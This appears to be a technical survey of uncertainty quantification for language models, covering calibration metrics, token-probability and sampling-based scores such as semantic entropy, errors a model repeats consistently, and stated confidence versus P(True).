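# Uncertainty quantification and robust generation for language models: methods, combinations and limits

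## What a confidence score is and how it is judged

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of documents and then tune it to answer questions. Its answers are equally fluent whether they are right or wrong. Researchers call a plausible statement a "hallucination" if it is false or unsupported by the supplied material. Two lines of work aim to make the answers more dependable. Uncertainty quantification attaches a number to an answer to show how far a reader should trust it. Robust generation is meant to keep the answer correct when the documents supplied with the question are irrelevant, false or contradictory.

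### Why a probable sentence is not a probably true one

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, given the question and the text so far. A decoding rule then picks a token (the most probable one, or a random draw), adds it to the text, and the step repeats. In their survey of the field, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole answer s to a question x as a product over its n tokens:

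p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) × p(s₂ | s₁, x) × … × p(sₙ | s₁ … sₙ₋₁, x)

This product can be lower than the chance that the answer is true. It shrinks as the answer gets longer, so ten tokens at 0.9 each multiply to about 0.35. It also depends on wording, because "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are separate strings that split the probability of one answer. And some questions have many right answers. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Don't You Know?* that if N answers are equally good, each can have at most 1/N of the probability. Any correct reply to "name a desert animal" therefore looks doubtful.

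Adding up the probabilities of an answer's different wordings solves part of this problem, but a deeper one remains. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, illustrate it with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A model that imitates text will produce "heads" as often as people write it, which may have little to do with the coin. A model tuned to give the best answer should put all its probability on "heads", because guessing heads every time is right most often. Neither probability measures the coin's 70% chance of heads. Text can also differ from the world on ordinary facts. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because few people write that a banana is yellow. They conclude that a model should write the probability out as part of its answer. The model is then at least being asked for the right quantity,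 but experiments have to show whether its number is accurate.

### Confidence and uncertainty scores

Confidence here means a number from 0 to 1 offered as the probability that a given answer is correct. An uncertainty score is any number, on any scale, that is meant to be higher when an answer is more likely to be wrong. Turning such a score into a confidence requires fitting a conversion on questions with known answers.

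Scores also differ in what they describe. Liu and colleagues write confidence as C(x, s), a property of one answer to one question, and uncertainty as U(x), a property of the question alone. Entropy is the standard example of a question-level score:

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y), summed over the possible answers y

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and largest when the probability is evenly spread. Semantic entropy applies the same formula to meanings, after grouping sampled answers that say the same thing. Uncertainty about a question can be low even when confidence in a particular answer is also low, as when a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95 but a random draw produces "Lyon". Usage varies in the literature. For example, Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, define uncertainty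 as the instability of a model's confidence over many trials.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency. Of the answers given at 0.7, about 70% should be right, and likewise at every other level:

P(correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c

Discrimination is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute values. Three measures cover most of the literature.

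Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts N answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten of equal width, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin b by the number of answers n_b in it:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

The Brier score, which comes from forecasting, is the mean squared difference between each confidence cᵢ and the outcome oᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

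Brier = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination:

AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ P(c⁺ = c⁻)

where c⁺ is the confidence of a randomly chosen right answer and c⁻ that of a randomly chosen wrong one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) puts it as a bet that the right answer has the higher confidence: AUROC is how often the bet wins, with 0.5 for guessing.

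Now take 100 answers, 60 of them right, and two models that differ only in the confidence they attach.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the 60 right answers | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Confidence on the 40 wrong answers | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.38 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.262 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated because 60% of the answers it scores at 0.6 are right, but its scores don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Model B ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but its ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38 because its scores are 0.1 too low for right answers and 0.8 too high for wrong ones.

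Which model is better depends on the user. Someone who takes the score at face value, and acts on an answer only if it is at least 75% likely to be right, will act on all 100 of Model B's answers and be wrong 40 times. With Model A, the same person will see a score of 0.6 and correctly hold off. Model B is better for someone who can set a threshold below which the model abstains, or declines to answer. With a threshold of 0.85, Model B gives 60 answers, all right, and abstains on the other 40. A threshold doesn't help with Model A, because the model would answer either every question or none.

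The two faults are not equally easy to repair, either. Relabel Model B's 0.9 as 1 and its 0.8 as 0, and its Brier score falls to zero. Model A contains nothing to relabel. The Brier score splits along these lines, into what *EpiCaR* (2026) lists as calibration, resolution and uncertainty:

Brier = calibration error − resolution + base uncertainty

Resolution measures how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from overall accuracy, and the base term depends only on how many answers are right (here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24). Model A scores 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 and Model B scores 0.262 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.262. These totals are close even though Model A has no resolution and Model B is poorly calibrated, which is a good reason not to report the Brier score alone. The Brier score does have the advantage of being a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by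 reporting the true probability. ECE lacks that property, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model can push its ECE towards zero by predicting overall accuracy every time.

The same paper rates ranking as less useful in deployment than calibration. That seems right for a person reading a score but wrong for a system that only filters answers. Caution about AUROC is still fair. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) points out that a model could reach a perfect AUROC even if its highest confidence across 10,000 answers was 0.001. Model B's user also needs past questions with known answers to find that the cutoff belongs at 0.85 rather than 0.7.

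Where to cut also depends on the stakes. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) contrasts an agent trading shares with a tool summarising papers for a course project; a sensible threshold for the trading agent would make the summariser useless. To avoid fixing one threshold, researchers often plot how the accuracy of the remaining answers changes as the system rejects more and more of the doubtful ones. The area under that accuracy–rejection curve is one summary. The prediction–rejection ratio (PRR) rescales it:

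PRR = (area for the score − area for random rejection) / (area for perfect ranking − area for random rejection)

A PRR of 1 means perfect ranking and 0 means no better than rejecting at random.

ECE depends on how the scores are binned. Putting Model B's 0.8 and 0.9 into one wide bin lowers its ECE from 0.38 to 0.26. All these figures also depend on the rule for deciding which answers are right, and Liu and colleagues warn that the choice of rule has a profound effect on results. The grader is often a language model, sometimes a small one, and its mistakes count against the confidence score.

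Another limit is that each real question has only one recorded outcome, so an event with a true probability of 0.7 appears in the data as a 1 or a 0. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *ProbabilityBench* by simulating peer review, covert leaks of information and loan defaults under rules that fix the exact probability of each case (one company's chance of default is 0.123). They then computed a subgroup version of calibration error from sampled outcomes. For peer review and loan defaults, it was above zero even for the exact probabilities, because taking absolute values turns noise into apparent error. ECE also takes absolute values, so a small ECE on a small test set may be due to noise alone.

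### Lack of knowledge and ambiguity

Uncertainty about an answer is usually divided into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, which more training data or a better model could reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the subject itself; *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a fair coin, which no amount of data makes predictable. In question answering, aleatoric uncertainty arises when a clear question has several right answers or when a question can be read in several ways. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) takes an example from an existing dataset: "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" has the answers "anagram" and "dyslexia".

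The right response to uncertainty depends on its cause. A model that lacks knowledge should search or abstain. If a question has several valid answers, the model can give any of them, and if the question is ambiguous, it should ask for clarification. Goloburda and colleagues wrote 539 questions in three versions, one for each cause, and tested three open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on them. On the ambiguous versions, the models overwhelmingly picked one interpretation and answered that. The uncertainty scores tracked answer quality best on the single-answer versions, where lack of knowledge was the main remaining source of uncertainty.

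Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain why. Let p* be the true distribution over answers and p the model's. Then

CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The left side, the cross-entropy, is total uncertainty. H(p*) is the ambiguity in the question, and the KL divergence, which measures how far p lies from p*, is the model's ignorance. When a question has one right answer, H(p*) is zero and the KL term is −log of the probability the model gives that answer. A widely spread p then means the model is ignorant. A concentrated p makes knowledge likely but does not guarantee it, since p may be concentrated on the wrong answer. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* bases its whole criticism on this last case. It argues that most current methods measure whether a model's answers agree with one another, and so miss mistakes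 the model makes consistently.

Even the guarantee fails when a question can have more than one right answer. Suppose a model gives "anagram" and "dyslexia" a probability of 0.5 each. Its ignorance is zero if both are equally right, but log 2 if only "anagram" is right. The model's output is the same in both cases, and Tomov and colleagues prove in general that no calculation on the output probabilities p alone can distinguish them. In their tests with Gemma 3 12B, they scored how well semantic entropy ranked questions by ignorance, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. The score fell from 0.91 on single-answer trivia to 0.55 on a set of multi-answer questions.

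The proof is solid, but the experiment is less reliable because it needs p*, which Tomov and colleagues estimated from how often Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the subject of the question. This uses how often something is written as a proxy for a fact about the world, which is exactly what Wagner and Abend object to. Counts from other text collections agreed closely, which shows that the estimate is stable but not that it is correct.

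Researchers also disagree about which questions are ambiguous. Tomov and colleagues treat TriviaQA, a standard set of trivia questions, as free of ambiguity. Staliūnaitė and colleagues put its ambiguous share at about 16%, and Abbasli and colleagues describe the uncertainty on it as largely aleatoric. The definitions themselves conflict too. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) shows this with a learner that has narrowed an event down to "certain" or "impossible". The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero if it is defined as how many remain. Kirchhof and colleagues add that a clarifying question can remove supposedly irreducible uncertainty in one turn. The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty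 is therefore useful only as roughly what Abbasli and colleagues call it, an "approximate analytical lens".

Some surveys divide uncertainty more finely. Liu and colleagues sort it by whether it enters through the input, the reasoning, the model's parameters or the sampled prediction. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) keeps input and parameters but replaces the other two with the token probabilities and the decoding rule. It groups the methods as Bayesian, ensemble, consensus-based (comparing several answers) and single-pass. Abbasli and colleagues use what is probably the simplest division for anyone choosing a method. Open-box methods need the model's internal numbers, while closed-box methods need only its text, which is often all that a customer of a commercial service has.

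### Documents, conflicts and changed conditions

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) directly addresses a model's lack of knowledge. A search step fetches passages from a collection, such as Wikipedia or a company's files, and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Without these passages, the model has only its stored knowledge, meaning what it can answer from its trained weights.

Retrieval noise means the bad passages that a search returns along with good ones. For a question about the year a bridge opened, a passage about a different bridge is irrelevant, one about the right bridge's architect is related but insufficient, and one with the wrong year is false. A relevance filter will not catch the false passage, because that passage fits the question as well as a correct one would.

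Evidence conflict is disagreement among passages, or between a passage and a model's stored knowledge. Some conflicts reflect real dispute. For example, Staliūnaitė and colleagues use a dataset in which "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" has evidence for both yes and no. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) count it as a hallucination when a model ignores the supplied text in favour of stored knowledge. But if the text is false, a model can answer correctly by ignoring it. Faithfulness to documents and correctness are therefore separate goals, and a confidence score fitted to one may not work for the other.

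Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions under which people fit or test a method and those under which they use it. The questions may change, from trivia to medicine or from English to a language with little training text. The right answers may change while the questions stay the same, as with the name of a prime minister. The model's accuracy may rise or fall. The serving conditions may also change, with a new model version, prompt or document collection. If harder questions cut accuracy from 60% to 30%, Model A's ECE rises from 0 to 0.3. Model B's threshold still works if its right answers still get 0.9 and its wrong ones 0.8, but checking this requires new labels. Statistical guarantees such as those of conformal prediction depend on exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the calibration and test cases would not change their joint probability. A shift can break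 this assumption.

Uncertainty quantification estimates which answers are likely to be wrong, while robust generation tries to prevent wrong answers. With a good threshold, Model B withholds its 40 wrong answers, but those 40 questions stay unanswered. Robust generation, such as filtering passages or training the model to resist false ones, might turn some of those 40 into right answers, but on its own it doesn't show which answers are still wrong. Each also interferes with the other. If better document handling raises accuracy from 60% to 75%, Model A's score of 0.6 is now 15 points too low and needs refitting.

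## Confidence from token probabilities and repeated answers

The uncertainty scores that need the least compute come from the token probabilities a language model already computes as it writes. Other scores need more compute because the model answers the same question several times and a program measures how much the answers agree. Developers can use both kinds on any question without first collecting questions with known answers, but neither kind checks an answer against anything outside the model.

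### Sequence probability and answer length

Instead of multiplying an answer's token probabilities, software usually adds their logarithms, and the sum with its sign reversed is an uncertainty score:

U(x, s) = −log p(s | x) = −Σ log p(sₜ | s₁ … sₜ₋₁, x)

Researchers call this score maximum sequence probability. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *UQLM*, a software toolkit for these methods, that such scores add no delay or generation cost but work only if the model's provider reveals token probabilities.

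Sequence probability is biased against long answers. A ten-token answer at 0.9 per token looks more doubtful than a one-token answer at 0.6, although the model was surer at every step. Length normalisation divides by the number of tokens T:

U_norm(x, s) = −(1/T) Σ log p(sₜ | s₁ … sₜ₋₁, x)

Perplexity is the exponential of this number. The two answers now average 0.6 and 0.9 per token, so their order reverses.

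Averaging can also hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If nine tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth, a year, has 0.3, the geometric mean is still 0.88. One remedy is to report the lowest token probability, and another is to weight each token by how much it bears on the answer. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, applied such weights to mean token entropy, which is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution averaged across the answer's tokens. Across 18 pairings of model and dataset, the weighting raised mean AUROC from 0.640 to 0.678.

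Normalisation doesn't always help. In *CoCoA*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For Llama 3.1 8B on question answering, perplexity had a prediction–rejection ratio of 0.532 against 0.395 for sequence probability when they scored the most probable of several sampled answers. When they scored the greedy answer, which takes the most probable token at each step, perplexity did slightly worse than sequence probability, at 0.381 against 0.409.

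### Predictive entropy and semantic entropy

A single answer shows little of what else the model might have written. Predictive entropy applies the entropy formula to whole answers. Nobody can sum over every possible string, but the entropy equals the average of −log p(s | x) over answers drawn from the model, so M samples give an estimate:

H ≈ −(1/M) Σ log p(sᵢ | x)

Differences in wording inflate this estimate. A model that splits evenly between two phrasings of "Paris" gets the same entropy, log 2, as one that splits evenly between Paris and Lyon. Vashurin and colleagues add that the estimate averages over answers the user never sees, and that it often performs worse than the plain score of the answer the user gets.

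Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar dealt with the wording problem in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), which introduced semantic entropy. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw M answers from the model at a temperature above zero. Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draws are.
2. Group answers that mean the same. A natural language inference (NLI) model, a smaller network trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, compares the answers in pairs. Two answers share a group only if each implies the other. "He died in Paris" implies "He died in France", but not the reverse, so these stay apart.
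3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group C, and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1.
4. Take the entropy of the group totals: SE = −Σ p(C) log p(C).

Versions differ at the third step. *CoE* (2026) adds up length-normalised probabilities, while *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) counts answers, which gives a group with six of ten samples 0.6. Counting doesn't require access to token probabilities.

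Suppose ten samples fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. By counting,

SE = −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats,

a nat being the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. The maximum for ten samples is log 10, or 2.30, and dividing by it gives 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten samples with the same meaning give a semantic entropy of 0, whether the answer is right or wrong.

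A threshold chosen for one implementation does not carry over to another. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that averages −log p(C) over the groups without weighting them by size, which gives 1.34 for the same ten samples.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) presents semantic entropy as a detector of "confabulations", meaning answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An arbitrary error tends to change from one sample to the next. The method was not meant to detect errors that the model repeats every time, a restriction that is easy to overlook when people describe semantic entropy as a hallucination detector.

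### Refinements since 2024

Later work has revised each step. About 60% of the time, ten draws will miss a meaning that has a 5% probability, and *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) corrects the count-based entropy for unseen meanings. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) changes the sampling so that the draws differ more in meaning. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Question Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* reports that fixed sampling temperatures produce miscalibrated confidence over meanings, and that fitting a single temperature helps.

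The grouping step may be the weakest. Hoche and colleagues tested NLI models on 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed mainly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." The average score was only 0.29, where 1 means equivalent. Such mistakes split one meaning into several groups and make a consistent model look uncertain. General-purpose sentence embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts lie close together, make the opposite mistake. They gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs in which only the key fact had changed.

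Hoche and colleagues therefore trained a small encoder to place two right answers to a question close together and a right and a wrong one far apart. They sampled the training answers from Llama 3.1 8B and had another model mark each one right or wrong. Replacing the NLI model with this encoder raised mean AUROC for semantic entropy from 0.610 to 0.726 and cut the time spent comparing 20 answers from 1.18 to 0.03 seconds per question. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) also drops the NLI model and groups answers by distance in embedding space.

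The gain is probably real, since it appeared in nearly every pairing tested. Its size is less certain because the standard version scored only 0.577 on TriviaQA in these experiments, while other researchers report 0.70 to 0.75 for other models on the same dataset. The training rule also assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing, which is false for prompts like "name a desert animal".

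### Graph measures for models that hide their probabilities

A developer who gets only text from a model can count group sizes, as above, or use a table of pairwise similarities instead. Let wᵢⱼ, between 0 and 1, be the similarity of answers i and j, averaged over both directions. The table W describes a graph in which the answers are points and the similarities are link strengths. The degree of an answer is the sum of its row, including its similarity of 1 to itself.

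The simplest graph measure, from the degree matrix D (the degrees placed on a diagonal), is

U_Deg = 1 − trace(D) / M²

With groups of 6, 3 and 1 answers, and similarities of 1 within a group and 0 across groups, the degrees add up to 36 + 9 + 1 = 46. The score is therefore 1 − 46/100 = 0.54, which is the chance that two answers picked at random (with replacement) belong to different groups.

A second measure estimates the number of meanings. It uses the eigenvalues λₖ of the normalised graph Laplacian, a matrix that encodes how well connected the graph is:

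L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

U_Eig = Σ max(0, 1 − λₖ)

Each separate group contributes one eigenvalue of zero, so the example scores 3. Groups of 8, 1 and 1 would also score 3, although their semantic entropy is only 0.64. Real similarities are rarely exactly 0 or 1, so in practice the score is a fractional count. Kernel language entropy, another graph measure, computes the entropy of the whole graph. It equals semantic entropy when links exist only within groups (*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, 2026).

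The choice among these formulas affects which answers are flagged as uncertain. In *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) listed the 10% of science questions on which one 32-billion-parameter model was most uncertain, once by semantic entropy and once by the eigenvalue measure. Based on the overlap they report, the two lists shared only about a quarter of their questions.

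### Combining probability with agreement

Agreement measures ignore how probable the model found the answer it gave, and semantic entropy describes the question rather than that answer. CoCoA, short for "confidence and consistency-based approaches", scores one particular answer s* by multiplying two terms:

U_CoCoA = u(s*) × (1/M) Σ (1 − g(s*, sᵢ))

Here u is a token-based score such as −log p or perplexity, and g is the similarity between s* and each sampled answer. In the running example, suppose the majority answer has a probability of 0.6 and the answer sampled only once has a probability of 0.1. The majority answer differs from 40% of the samples and scores 0.51 × 0.4 = 0.20. The answer sampled once differs from 90% and scores 2.30 × 0.9 = 2.07. Semantic entropy is 0.90 for both.

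Vashurin and colleagues chose multiplication because it worked better than addition in their tests, not because a theory required it. CoCoA improved on the token score alone in nearly every comparison across their three base models, which had not been tuned to act as assistants.

Unlike the sum, the product loses any uncertainty indicated by the token probabilities when every sample matches s*, because the second term is then zero. For high-risk uses, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, suggest a more cautious rule that takes the larger of the two terms. This would keep that uncertainty but reject more good answers.

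### What each score costs

With ten samples (M = 10), the compute requirements are roughly as follows. A comparison is one run of the NLI or similarity model, which is much smaller than the language model.

| Score | Access needed | Answers generated | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, perplexity, mean token entropy | Token probabilities | 1 | 0 |
| Predictive entropy | Token probabilities | 10 | 0 |
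| Semantic entropy | Token probabilities | 10 | up to 90 |
| Count-based semantic entropy, graph measures | Text only | 10 | up to 90 |
| CoCoA | Token probabilities | 11 | 10 |
| Semantic Energy (below) | Raw token scores | 10 | up to 90 |

Sampling methods need one more generation if the answer shown to the user is generated separately, as is common. Hobelsberger and colleagues used 5 or 10 samples, and Hoche and colleagues used 20. Some services return several samples from one request, which reduces waiting time but not computation.

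### The same wrong answer every time

Drawing more samples gives a better estimate of what the model tends to write, but doesn't show whether it is true. If a model puts nearly all its probability on a wrong answer, the samples will agree, and every score based on agreement will indicate certainty.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They count an error as self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning as that answer. They tested how well each score separated these errors from right answers on trivia and science questions, using four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors and 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples.

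That collapse is almost automatic, because the definition selects errors on which the samples agree. The result for token probability is more informative. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* suggests that token confidence could in principle catch a repeated error, since a model may give the same answer every time and still assign it a low probability. Tan and colleagues found little sign of this. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.63 on repeated errors, compared with 0.65 to 0.86 on other errors.

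Such errors are not rare. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined questions on which all of a model's samples agreed. For Qwen3-8B, about 44% of these unanimous answers were wrong on a set of Chinese questions and 25% on TriviaQA. For a 21-billion-parameter model, the figures were 23% and 14%. Tan and colleagues compared nine models of 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that errors that varied between samples became much less common with size, while repeated errors held steady or rose slightly and so made up a growing share of the mistakes. It is unknown whether this trend continues in today's much stronger models.

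One cause appears to be preference tuning, which trains a model towards the kind of answer people prefer. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten answers per question from Qwen3-14B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. All ten answers had the same meaning on 1.0% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the tuned one. A tuned Mistral 7B stayed at 1.0%, so the effect depends heavily on the model and its training. The measured share also depends on how answers are grouped. On the full set of 790 questions, it was 40% when answers were grouped by shared words and 79% when they were grouped by embeddings. Raising the temperature to 1.5 barely helped, leaving the share at 38% by shared words.

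### Does Semantic Energy measure lack of knowledge?

Ma and colleagues trace the failure to the way a model produces probabilities. Its last layer gives every token v in the vocabulary a raw score, or logit, z(v). The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(z) over the vocabulary

Converting logits to probabilities discards their overall level. With a vocabulary of two tokens, logits of 10 and 8 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 2 and 0. Ma and colleagues argue that this level is informative because logits are higher where a model has had more training. They also argue that semantic entropy captures only the randomness of generation, while logits can also reveal missing knowledge.

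Their repair keeps the sampling and grouping but replaces the probability of a group C with an "energy", a term borrowed from physics:

U(C) = −(1/M) Σ (mean logit of the tokens in s), summed over the answers s in C

This value is the negative of the group's share of the samples times its average logit. Lower values mean more certainty, so an answer is rated more certain when more samples agree on it or when its logits are higher. When all the samples agree, the share is 1, and the value differs between questions only because the logits do.

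Across all questions, Semantic Energy raised AUROC by 3 to 6 percentage points over semantic entropy for the two models tested. On questions where all sampled answers had the same meaning, its AUROC was 59% to 67%, compared with 50% for semantic entropy, which gives all such questions the same score. Semantic Energy would still rate many repeated errors as more reliable than correct answers.

The claim about knowledge is harder to support. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives

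z(v) = log p(v) + log Z

For unanimous answers, Semantic Energy is therefore the length-normalised uncertainty minus the average of log Z, and only log Z is new. Testing whether log Z adds anything would require a comparison with plain length-normalised probability on the same questions. The main results of Ma and colleagues compare Semantic Energy only with semantic entropy, which cannot beat chance when the answers are unanimous. Liu found that ordinary token entropy, which needs only one answer, reached an AUROC of 0.603 on unanimous questions. Liu used a different model and different questions, and the automatic grading agreed only moderately with the reference answers, but the result suggests that ordinary token probabilities could account for much of Semantic Energy's gain.

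Training also leaves log Z loosely determined. Adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not the probabilities or the training loss, so two models could make identical predictions on every text and still differ in energy. Ma and colleagues concede that logits are not strictly energies, and attribute their energy-like behaviour to the way developers initialise and regularise networks. Tomov and colleagues proved that output probabilities cannot separate ignorance from ambiguity, but their proof does not apply to log Z, which is not a function of those probabilities. Log Z could therefore carry information about ignorance, but that needs a separate test.

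AUROC against correctness can't show whether energy detects gaps in knowledge, because models also make confident mistakes about things they know. Simhi and colleagues selected questions that a model answered correctly and consistently when asked directly, then changed the prompt slightly until it gave a wrong answer. Between 9% and 43% of these errors were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the dataset and the certainty measure. The measures included token probability and semantic entropy. A score that flags such an error has detected a mistake about something the model knows. A fair test would sort errors by whether the model knows the answer and check whether energy differs between the two groups. An average logit from one model also fits neither of the definitions of epistemic uncertainty that Kirchhof and colleagues contrast. Semantic Energy is better described as another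 hybrid of agreement and token scores, with a modest advantage when the samples agree.

### Bringing in outside evidence

A different model can provide evidence that more samples from the same model cannot. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* builds on this pattern and adds a term for disagreement among a few models of similar size. The term can be computed from the models' text alone, and the paper reports that disagreement is higher on wrong answers precisely when a model's own answers agree. The method requires running several more models and cannot detect errors that all of them share.

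Developers can also estimate confidence using past questions with known answers, which they need anyway to turn these scores into confidences. Hobelsberger and colleagues rescaled sequence probability to run from 0 to 1 using the smallest value and the 98th percentile in their test set, but a rescaled score of 0.7 depends on which other questions are in the set and does not mean a 70% chance of being right. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) instead trains a small classifier to predict correctness from the existing scores and the model's record on the most similar past questions. The classifier can give a unanimous answer low confidence if the labelled set contains similar questions that the model often got wrong.

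## Confidence that the model states, and training it to be accurate

A developer can ask the model how sure it is, as Wagner and Abend recommend, instead of computing a score from token probabilities or repeated samples. But many models state high confidence whatever the question. Researchers first tried to fix this with better prompts, and they increasingly train models to state their confidence accurately.

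### Two ways of asking

Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes out, such as "80%" or "almost certain". When prompted, the model can give it in the same reply as the answer or in reply to a follow-up message. Measuring it requires only the model's text output.

The other way is to show the model its answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read the probability the model gives to the word "true", known as P(True). Measuring it requires token probabilities or many repeated true-or-false replies, but it can take any value between 0 and 1.

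Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced P(True) and tested it on models of up to 52 billion parameters, with tasks that included trivia, arithmetic and code. P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones, and did so better in larger models. It was well calibrated when the prompt included solved examples and less so without them. Adding several of the model's other sampled answers to the prompt also helped, presumably because "Lyon" looks less likely to be right when four other samples are "Paris". This variant relies partly on agreement between samples, so it probably also misses errors that the model repeats every time.

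### Whether stated confidence beats token probabilities

Instruction tuning and preference tuning, which turn a base model into an assistant, distort its token probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of six open-weight models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Tuning raised the ECE of the answer probabilities by 0.13 on average, and the chat format added another 0.03.

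Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested whether tuned models could state better numbers than their probabilities implied. These are the ECE figures for GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT:

| Source of the confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ (science) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten samples giving the commonest answer | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| P(True), estimated by sampling | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
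| Number stated with one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Numbers stated with four guesses, keeping the highest | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |

Tian and colleagues estimated token probabilities from ten samples, because most of the services did not reveal them. The usual summary, that stated confidence beat token probabilities in chat models, is therefore slightly off. The gain was mostly in calibration. The area under the accuracy–rejection curve on TriviaQA barely changed for GPT-3.5 (0.869 for sampling, 0.879 for one stated guess) and fell slightly for GPT-4. For Llama 2 70B, stating a number halved the ECE but made the ranking clearly worse, from 0.865 to 0.793.

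Later work has made the comparison between stated confidence and token probability look less settled. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its token probability. Token probability had a mean AUROC of 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the prompt that had produced the answer, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence. The choice of preceding text changed which measure scored better in 8 of the 20 pairings of model and dataset. Using the original prompt seems fairer, since it describes what the model did when it answered. Measured this way, token probability beat stated confidence on average in both ranking and calibration.

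P(True) also does better than stated numbers in recent open models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that it had the lowest ECE in five of six tuned models in the chat format. For Llama 3.1 70B, its ECE was 0.11, compared with 0.41 for stated percentages. They also found that confidence in an answer was higher when it appeared as the model's own reply than when it appeared in the user's message, by an average of 0.16 for P(True), 0.18 for percentages and 0.27 for phrases.

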